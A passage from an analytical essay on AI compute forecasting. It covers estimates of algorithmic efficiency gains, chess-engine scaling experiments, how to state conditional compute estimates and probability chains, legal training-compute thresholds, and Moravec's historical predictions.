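Other estimates are close to 3× a year. Whitfill and colleagues got about 3.5× from their work on time horizons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) got about 3× from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and using only openly available models to limit the effect of competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result alongside the eight-month halving time and a guess of 4× a year by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the price study measured the cost of running models, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run by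 spending more on its training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a longer record by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They needed to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. For that they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which comes in several sizes trained by the same recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The best models were improving by a further 0.297 units a year that extra compute didn't explain. The efficiency gain is therefore

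e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6× a year

This result is sensitive to the exponent. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, while using only Llama 3.1, where compute appeared to help less, gives 20×. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different. They trusted the Llama 3.1 data less but had no strong reason to exclude it.

A simpler method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with record-low compute, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this at several levels and took a weighted average of the slopes, which came to 60× a year. Epoch AI reports a median of 16× from the same work, and an overall guess of 20× with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. Each line has so few models that an accident of timing can produce an absurd rate. For example, OpenAI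 released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and a fifth of the training compute, which taken literally is a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million, times a year.

Catching up with an existing model is also easier than going beyond it. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, a thirtyfold gain if we ignore the compute used to train the teacher. But distillation can't produce the first model at a new level of performance, because no teacher exists yet. High catch-up rates are therefore evidence of how soon others can copy a system after someone builds it, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the compute needed to build the first one is falling.

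In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that better algorithms, counting all stages of training, were equivalent to 10× more compute each year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Anson Ho, who made the guess, said it might change from day to day.

### Gains that grow with scale

At 10× a year, methods would have become a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two models aren't very different in design. To look for inventions that could explain such a gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

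The gains from individual improvements didn't multiply. If each had worked independently, going from an older network to the modern transformer should have cut the compute needed 21.7-fold, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't fit that engine, so the comparison would give the modern engine too much credit.

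The older network was an LSTM, one of the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. With C as training compute in FLOP, the fitted curves were:

- LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. The LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 90 times as much for 10¹⁸ FLOP, and about 3,000 times as much for 10²² FLOP. The transformer's efficiency gain therefore grows as the target loss gets lower. It also depends on which model sets the target. A transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP using about 1/340 of the compute, a smaller gain than 3,000 because the LSTM's loss is easier to reach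 than that of a transformer trained with the same amount.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues advised contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady progress from many inventions may therefore have come from these two yielding larger gains as training budgets rose.

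The rate then depends on the older design chosen for comparison. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. The advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. A reference date is shorthand for the methods in use at that date, so it is ambiguous if several were in use.

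These totals are extrapolated a long way, from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to models trained with about 10²² FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can bring the total as low as 485-fold or as high as about 36,000-fold.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found supporting evidence at small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The data stay the same, so the contest isolates gains from better methods. Efficiency rose about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2× with a rough allowance for better data. Both rates are well below those for leading models.

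Scale can't explain every improvement, though. Ho notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### When no amount of old compute is enough

A larger gain on harder targets is awkward for the unit but not fatal. The worse case is an old method that stops improving. Suppose an old method and a new one follow the same scaling law, in which excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.155, except that the old method has a flaw that always adds 0.02. To reach an excess loss of 0.1, the old method must get the rest of its loss down to 0.08, which takes (0.1/0.08)^(1/0.155) ≈ 4 times as much compute as the new method uses. The factor rises quickly as the target gets harder:

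| Target excess loss | Extra compute the old method needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4-fold |
| 0.03 | 1,200-fold |
| 0.021 | 340 million-fold |
| 0.02 or less | no amount is enough |

In the last row, the new system's effective compute can't be expressed in the old method's FLOP. The formal definition by Gundlach and colleagues likewise leaves the efficiency gain undefined wherever the old algorithm levels off before matching the new one's performance.

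Vanessa Kosoy raised the problem in 2021, in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue about biological anchors. Carl Shulman, who has written on AI forecasting, had argued that hardware growth explained more of AI's progress than growth in human research effort, so forecasters should give it most of their attention. Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether chatbots like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 "however we scale them up".

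The Go example is less clear-cut than Kosoy suggested. Hsu had planned a search machine that might have needed only about 150 times as many operations per second as AlphaGo Zero, but nobody built it. ELIZA is a much better example because it applies a fixed set of rules to whatever the user types, so a faster computer would only make it give the same replies sooner. No amount of extra compute would make it match GPT-3, so GPT-3's compute can't be converted into "ELIZA FLOP".

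Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, replied that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which more compute makes it better, followed by sharply diminishing returns. A new algorithm may do only modestly better than an old one within the old one's range, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving beyond it. Researchers switch to new algorithms as the old ones reach diminishing returns, so performance can keep rising smoothly with compute even though no single algorithm would get that far. Xu's model starts with a probability distribution over the 2020 FLOP that transformative AI needs, and assumes that the number of 2020 FLOP each real FLOP is worth grows at a predictable rate.

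Kosoy accepted that this could justify treating biology as an upper limit, provided we can discover any algorithm evolution used, but doubted that one smooth curve would connect very different algorithms. The conversion also needs a scale of general ability that covers both today's programs and people, a sort of "real life elo" like the ratings of chess players. Cotra's neural network anchors describe training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods. If those methods levelled off and others replaced them, the new ones might need a completely different amount of compute.

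Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods. He pointed to his list of imaginary systems that could be trained with that much compute and asked what would stop them from being transformative. Kosoy replied that the question was what the number meant, and that its size didn't matter yet. Kokotajlo then distinguished what "2020 FLOP" means from whether an astronomical amount would be needed. He added that he gave little weight to the neural network anchors himself, and that Cotra's framework didn't depend on them.

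Kokotajlo is right that the unit has a clear meaning. "The 2020 FLOP needed for transformative AI" is the smallest amount that would produce it with the methods of 2020, and the quantity exists if some finite amount would be enough. Kosoy's objection is strongest on the factual question of whether any amount would be enough, because nobody will ever run 10³⁵ FLOP on 2020 methods to find out. A forecaster can still use the unit by giving some probability to "no amount is enough". Cotra gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would suffice. The remaining 20% can include the possibility that no amount is enough, but her figure doesn't separate it from the possibility that a larger amount would be.

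Xu gives up the literal meaning of a 2020 FLOP and treats it as a step along the trend of the best algorithm at each date, so it no longer matters whether the old methods level off. But this version requires an estimate of how far along the trend transformative AI lies. Ho and colleagues built a scale that partly meets Kosoy's request for a real-life Elo rating, since it compares models that have never taken the same tests. It puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, but nobody knows what score a transformative system would get.

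### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess already has the ratings that Kosoy wanted, and the old programs can still be run. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano offered $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments that would separate the effect of better software from that of better hardware. A researcher named Hippke ran several such experiments in 2021.

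Elo ratings turn results into a scale on which a lead of 200 points means scoring about 76% of the available points. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading program of 2016, and repeatedly halved the number of positions it could examine per move:

| Positions per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 273,000 | 3030 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

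Each row has a sixty-fourth of the compute of the row above. Multiplying compute by 64 adds 1,127 points at the low end but only 272 at the high end, where the last doubling adds 14. These are the diminishing returns that Xu described. They set in at different points for different programs, and a rival, Houdini 3, kept gaining strongly up to about four times as many positions per move.

Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. With the old software and modern hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware had contributed much more than software. But if the target is the playing strength of 2015, software contributed far more, because extra compute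 can hardly bring an old program up to that level.

So which kind of progress looks larger depends on the target, even with the same programs and computers. A 50-fold saving over the 21 years from Fritz to Stockfish 8 is about 1.2× a year. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke set a harder target and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, or 1.5× a year. Good desktop processors became eight times faster over those eight years, which let the old version close 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on whose ratings you use. These games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer ones might give a different factor. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use to judge positions.

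Hippke also tested a much older program, Rebel 6, against a current version of Stockfish on the same modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so there was no way to tell how far behind it was, let alone how much extra compute it would need to match Stockfish.

Shulman pointed out that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware either, and took this as evidence for Christiano's view that much software work consists of adapting programs to bigger machines. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that modern Stockfish beats old programs even with equal resources, except on computers so old that they have too little memory to load it. If that is typical, better software produces gains that hardware growth alone wouldn't have.

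The chess results support Kosoy on the main point. An efficiency gain measured on a target that old software can reach may be far too small for a target it can barely reach, and useless for one it can't reach at all. We don't know which of these describes an unbuilt AI system. Hippke could find where Stockfish 8 levels off by running it on an ordinary computer, but finding where the training methods of 2020 level off would mean spending the largest budgets of 2026 on obsolete designs, and even that might not be enough.

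## How to state a conditional estimate

"AGI needs an exaflop" is an incomplete estimate because "exaflop" could mean an amount of computation, 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The amount is only a tenth of what it took to train ResNet-152, and a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would finish it in 17 minutes, so the speaker more likely means the speed. That could be the speed of the finished system or of the computer that trains it. If it is a training speed, the estimate also needs a duration. For example, a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4's training took.

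### Filling in the missing parts

The table below makes the claim usable for one design, the brain simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond. With 10¹⁵ synapses and one FLOP per update, this simulation requires about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

| What to state | Completed claim |
|---|---|
| Task and standard | Any job a skilled remote worker can do, as well and as fast |
| Design | A whole-brain simulation that updates each synapse every millisecond |
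| Date of the methods | Simulation software of 2020 |
| Kind of compute | Running compute, as a rate, with nothing for scanning a brain or writing the software |
| Memory and bandwidth | Assumed ample |
| Bound or best guess | Best guess at what would be enough for this design, and no claim about the minimum |
| Spread | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (10¹⁴ synapses) to 10²⁰ FLOP/s (10¹⁵ synapses, 100 FLOP per update) |
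| What would change it | Higher if dendrites or cell chemistry matter, and a thousandth or less if updating a synapse only when a spike arrives works as well |

Few people will quote the full statement. A version short enough to quote whole is "if a brain simulation of this kind works, about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would probably be enough to run it at human speed". It keeps the reference to the design and the word "enough", which people most often leave out.

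The completed claim still doesn't include the probability that anyone will build such a simulation or that it will work. Someone could be confident in the 10¹⁸ figure and still give the design a 2% chance, because they expect another kind of system to do the job first. Neuroscience mainly informs the number, while the chance that developers choose the design also depends on money, fashion and the available alternatives.

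Carlsmith's wording is a good model. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is "enough", and unlikely that more than 10²¹ is "required". The two words distinguish sufficient compute from minimum compute. He says his probabilities are degrees of confidence, not frequencies, and he ties his most specific ones to a single type of brain model. He also helps readers allow for bias by warning that the experts he interviewed weren't a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favored people who expect low figures.

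### Three designs and one median

When several designs are possible, the forecaster needs a compute estimate and a probability for each. Suppose a forecaster is considering three designs for a future system and wants to know how likely it is that 10²⁸ FLOP would be enough to train it. The forecaster gives each design a median training requirement with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and so is about 68% sure that the true figure is within a factor of 100 of the median. Each design's weight is the probability that developers will use it and that it will work.

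| Design | Weight | Median (FLOP) | Chance that 10²⁸ is enough for it | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10³⁰ | 16% | 9.5% |
| B | 25% | 10²⁵ | 93% | 23.3% |
| C | 10% | 10³³ | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| None of these | 5% | unknown | counted as 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 33% |

The fourth column is calculated from a bell curve. For design A, 10²⁸ is two orders of magnitude, or one standard deviation, below the median, so 16% of the curve lies below it. For design B, 10²⁸ is one and a half standard deviations above the median, so 93% lies below it.

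Design B accounts for about 70% of the total, although the forecaster thinks design A is more than twice as likely to be used. Anyone who wants to know whether 10²⁸ FLOP will be enough should therefore spend most of their time on design B.

Quoting only the median of the whole mixture, about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, hides this. A reader who assumes a single bell curve around that median, with the same spread of two orders of magnitude, would put the chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough at 22% instead of 33%. The error is worse at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the reader would get about 1% but the mixture gives 13%, nearly all of it from design B. If you were setting a legal threshold or deciding how soon to prepare, that difference could matter more than the median.

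The median can also hide how much new evidence changes the estimate. Suppose a company trains design B with 10²⁸ FLOP and it fails. That failure would be surprising if B were the design that works, so B's weight should fall from 25% to about 2%, and the chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough falls from 33% to 12.5%. But the median rises only to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which looks like a small revision when estimates in the field differ by ten orders of magnitude or more.

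The weights depend on the compute figures, though, because nobody will use 10³³ FLOP on design C if design B works with 10²⁵. A forecaster who sets the weights only by how promising each design looks in principle will give too much weight to the designs that need the most compute.

### Losing the condition

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). They forecast hardware prices, spending on AI and algorithmic efficiency. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and kept her distribution for the compute required. This gave a 35% chance that someone could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2070.

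The 35% figure holds only if Cotra's model is right, and the superforecasters never gave it themselves. When asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, they gave a median of 3.75%. That question defined transformative AI by a year of economic growth above 15%, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but most of the superforecasters probably didn't accept Cotra's model. Hadshar is careful about this distinction. A newspaper that reported "superforecasters see a 35% chance of transformative AI" would have dropped the condition and changed the meaning.

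Cotra's probabilities have a similar condition. They are probabilities that some project could afford enough training compute using "contemporary ML methods". She expected them to be too high for dates like 2025, when missing data, testing or regulation might hold a project back, and too low for 2075, because researchers would probably have found a different method by then.

People also mistake an upper bound for a median. If the brute-force training Cotra describes would work, her figures are a soft upper bound, because developers might find a method that needs less compute. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra, defends her report on those grounds. Cotra preferred to treat the result as "a rough central estimate", since she thought other distortions roughly offset the possibility of more efficient methods. In Epoch AI's version of the Direct Approach,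 a soft bound of 10³² FLOP corresponds to a central estimate of 10³⁰, so a reader who takes the bound for the median is off by a factor of 100.

The same thing happens to probabilities. Karnofsky summarizes Cotra's report as giving a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reads the same report as giving 18%. The two are consistent, but anyone who remembers only "10%" will understate the 18% figure by nearly half.

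Treating related estimates as independent makes their average look more reliable than it is. Suppose nine people estimate the brain's FLOP/s, and each is typically wrong by two orders of magnitude. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by 2/√9 ≈ 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5. Now suppose most of each error comes from a shared assumption, such as that spikes at synapses are the right thing to count. If the shared part is 1.8 orders of magnitude and each person's own part is 0.9, each estimate is as uncertain as before, since √(1.8² + 0.9²) ≈ 2. But averaging reduces only the individual part, from 0.9 to 0.3, so the average is still typically wrong by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly 70.

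### One value for an uncertain input

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the answer moves. Several people have done this to Cotra's model, with these results:

| Source of the inputs | Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2–3.5 | about 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 1.3–1.6 | about 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 1–1.3 | about 2032 |
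| Superforecasters | 1.6 | about 2090 |

The new inputs in the middle rows come from Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Hobbhahn also lowered the running compute relative to the brain and moved weight from the genome and evolution anchors to others, so the table can't show how much of the change came from faster algorithms.

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their forecast was still about 40 years later. According to Hadshar, this is mainly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5, and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. Over 25 years, Cotra's rates would make the largest affordable run about a million times bigger, while the superforecasters' rates would make it only about 540 times bigger.

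Hobbhahn's main statistical complaint is that the model uses one fixed value for rates like these, so its range of dates is too narrow. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system needs 10³¹ FLOP with the methods of 2020, give or take two orders of magnitude, and efficiency improves fivefold a year. After ten years the requirement has fallen to 10²⁴, and the uncertainty is still two orders of magnitude. But if the yearly gain could easily be anything from 3× to 9×, that adds about 0.25 orders of magnitude of uncertainty per year, or 2.5 after ten years. The combined uncertainty is √(2² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.2 orders of magnitude. The chance that the requirement is 10²⁰ or less rises from 2% to 11%, as does the chance that it is 10²⁸ or more. The median stays at 10²⁴, so a forecaster who looks only at the median won't see the added uncertainty.

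*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* draws the stronger conclusion that allowing for uncertainty in the inputs would widen the final distribution so much that the model might hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty about dates. The comment acknowledges that Cotra's own claims are modest and that she did a sensitivity analysis.

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the model's complexity was misleading. As Astral Codex Ten reports the argument, the model mostly repackages the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, will continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that calculating what follows from this one is still useful. Nostalgebraist's complaint that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs holds up better. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and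 she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then adjusted its result towards slower progress. Admitting how little research she had done was good practice, but a formal sensitivity analysis of that input would also have shown how much the forecast date depended on it, and so where another month of research would have helped most.

### Ten steps to less than 1%

Some forecasters put the conditions into a chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, define transformative AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They point out that this is a much higher bar than an expensive superhuman machine. They then list ten things that would have to happen by 2043, and give the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones happen:

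| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
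| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Critics object that the method makes almost anything look unlikely, since you can always split an event into more steps. They call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Whether the criticism applies here depends on how the individual probabilities were chosen and whether every step is necessary.

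People find it hard to imagine that the early steps have succeeded and adjust the later numbers enough. Take an invented chain of ten steps, each with a 60% chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives 0.6%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress is generally fast, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it is slow, in which case each has 25%. Each step still has a 60% chance on its own, but the chance that all ten happen is now

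0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 30%

Every success is evidence that progress is fast, so the correct conditional probabilities climb from 60% to 80%, 90% and 94%, and then stay near 95%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they made this kind of adjustment. Their figure for chips and power would have been much lower than 46% without the earlier successes. A reader can't verify this from the table, because the steps differ in difficulty, so their probabilities needn't climb even with the adjustment.

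Small errors in the same direction also compound. Raising only the five technical probabilities by half, so that 40% becomes 60% and 16% becomes 24%, multiplies the result by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 and brings it to 3%.

A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. If AI became very good at research before it could do physical work cheaply, it might help invent the robots and the better chips, and the steps would happen in another order or for other reasons. The forecaster has to include such routes in the conditional probabilities or add them separately. Robots are necessary for "nearly all valuable tasks" but not for Cotra's remote worker, so the two targets need different tables.

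The lowest number in the chain, 16% for the running cost, depends on a compute estimate. A V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020. Spread over three years of continuous use, and ignoring electricity, $25 an hour would pay for about 66 of them, or 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is several times 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for the type of brain model he favored. If the true requirement is 10²¹ FLOP/s, though, costs would have to fall by a factor of 150,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had a gap of that size in mind, since they thought hardware and software would have to improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Someone who accepted 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might replace the 16% with near certainty, which would raise their answer to 2.5%. The chain would be easier to argue about if they had stated the assumed FLOP/s and design next to the probability.

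The 0.4% estimate is for transformative AGI by 2043, and it doesn't imply that such systems are impossible or very distant. Sanders notes that the paper's estimate for 2100 is 41%, and he guesses, without much thought, about 3% by 2053. He also considers AGI by 2043 far more likely than transformative AGI by then. Summarizing the result as "Experts give AGI less than 1%" would omit both the date and the requirement that the AGI be transformative.

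### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful estimate is conditional on its own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for scientific estimates of catastrophes, such as the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

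A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of an event X if the report's argument A is sound. For example, a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The reader's total estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

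We can do the same with the 0.4%. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the ten-step argument is badly flawed, and a 10% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if it is. Both numbers are guesses. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2.3%, most of which comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

This matters much less for probabilities in the middle. In the three-design example, a 20% chance of a serious flaw, with even odds if there is one, changes 33% to 36%. It matters for confident claims in either direction, including a claim that some huge amount of compute would almost certainly be enough. The 5% for "none of these" doesn't cover a serious flaw, because it is for designs the forecaster hasn't thought of, and the flaw could be a wrong scaling law used for all three medians.

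Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. For a compute estimate, the theory might be that bigger networks trained on more data keep getting more capable. The model might be a particular formula for how many examples a network needs. Calculation errors, such as Sandberg's wrong logarithm and the wrong constants in the Chinchilla law, are the easiest to overlook. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and an audit that found errors in 88% of spreadsheets in real use. They consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk estimates. At that rate, an estimate with 100 such calculations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake.

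The best way to guard against an error in one argument is to make a second that doesn't share its assumptions. Both could still be wrong, but that is less likely than a single argument being wrong.

### Thresholds in law

A legal threshold for training compute also contains an estimate, though lawmakers rarely state its conditions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such thresholds as a first filter because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts and an outsider can check it, neither of which is true of a model's abilities. They don't think a threshold alone should decide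 which safety measures a company must take, and the EU Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous.

In the form used above, the EU's number means something like "with the methods of about 2023, matching the most advanced models takes around 10²⁵ FLOP". The estimate needs a date because the compute required falls as methods improve. If efficiency improves 3× a year, matching those same models three years later takes 10²⁵/27 ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 10× a year it takes 10²². A threshold that stays at 10²⁵ then misses new models as capable as the ones that prompted the law.

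Both measures provided for updates, but it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. The EU definition refers to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models, and Heim and Koessler read it as following the frontier. They mention a threshold that would automatically stay one order of magnitude below the largest training run. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest, that would be about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability would have fallen to 4 × 10²³ FLOP by then at the slower rate of progress. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 250 because they correspond to different tasks, matching the best model of the day and matching the best model of 2023.

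Even on the second reading, the legal threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as an upper limit, since society may learn to defend itself against a given AI ability, or regulators may find that models they worried about are harmless. A falling threshold would also catch more universities and small companies. The Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" as another reason for an update, which Heim and Koessler think may be a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more people afford 10²⁵ FLOP, but they don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

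Some of Heim and Koessler's own advice depends on how models were trained when they wrote it. They recommended counting only the first stage of training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute. That rule would leave out more than half of the total for a model that makes a billion long attempts at problems during reinforcement learning, like the example in the discussion of scaling laws.

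## From an amount of compute to a date

To turn a compute estimate into a date, a forecaster needs three premises:

1. The task needs an amount of compute X.
2. Someone will be able to afford X in year Y.
3. Suitable software will exist soon after that.

If all three are true, machines will do the task soon after year Y. Bostrom (1998) followed the same steps in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* to make a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. He looked at estimates of the brain's processing power, when hardware would match it, and ways of creating the software.

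The third premise can remain false for decades. Any laptop is fast enough to simulate the roundworm's nervous system, but nobody has a complete model of it.

The second premise depends heavily on the buyer's budget. Yudkowsky reports that in 2001 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. In 2020, the V100 chip gave about 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. If computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year from then, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2023, roughly 600 times less than Kurzweil expected. But anyone with $2 million could have reached 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2020 by buying 200 of these chips. At that growth rate, a buyer with $1 million can afford a given speed 17 years before a buyer with $1,000.

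### What Moravec predicted

For more than 20 years, Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, published predictions of when machines would reach human level. According to Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted "strong AI" in about 2010. A commenter on the dialogue called this a misreading. In the passage, Moravec predicts that a $10 million supercomputer will reach the brain's speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer will do so by 2030. Another commenter pointed to a page that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. Kirkus Reviews quotes the opening line, in which Moravec expects robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years", or by 2038.

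His other writings help to settle the dispute. In the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he calculated that the standard computer in AI laboratories was about a million times too slow to match a person. He expected that in about ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power. The later texts are *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) and the article *Rise of the Robots*.

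| Written | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Hardware available | Machines match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | a million times a laboratory computer | about 1986, for $1 million | perhaps in the 1980s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | by 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | 2028 to 2038 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, in cheap machines | about 2048 |
| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | | starting by 2050 |

So 2010 was Moravec's date for the hardware, and he expected the machines two or three decades later. Yudkowsky replied to the commenters that Moravec may have revised a failing prediction by 1998, but the 1988 book already gives the dates 2028 and 2038. The 1976 essay would have been a better target for criticism, because its prediction of human equivalence within about a decade was badly wrong.

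In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains why his forecast dates moved later. In the early 1970s he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, which could connect a million small computers in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for one. He then assumed an effort like those that went into weapons laboratories, which would take about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too and was waiting for the hardware to become cheap. Most of the delay in his forecasts therefore came from lowering his guess about how much anyone would spend.

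These changes are also relevant to Platt's law, the joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Yudkowsky uses it against Cotra, whose 2020 report gave a date in the early 2050s. Moravec's forecasts don't fit the law, since they went from 10 years ahead to about 50. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, also doubts that a trend line through past forecasts would match it. He adds that a 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 would have been impressive for a technology with no roadmap, given that his own median was about 2060. Moravec's actual dates look even more impressive if human-level machines arrive around 2030.

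Moravec's hardware forecast was good. By 2004, he notes, several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second, and Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. That is about the speed needed to run the 100-billion-parameter language model used as an example throughout, at 50 tokens a second. But these machines were far too slow to train the model, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 19,000 years on the Virginia Tech machine.

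### Why the software was supposed to follow

In 1976, Moravec argued by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but designing an aircraft with a weak engine is extremely hard. With a strong enough engine, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can learn aerodynamics from bad airplanes that get off the ground. He thought brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed faster machines.

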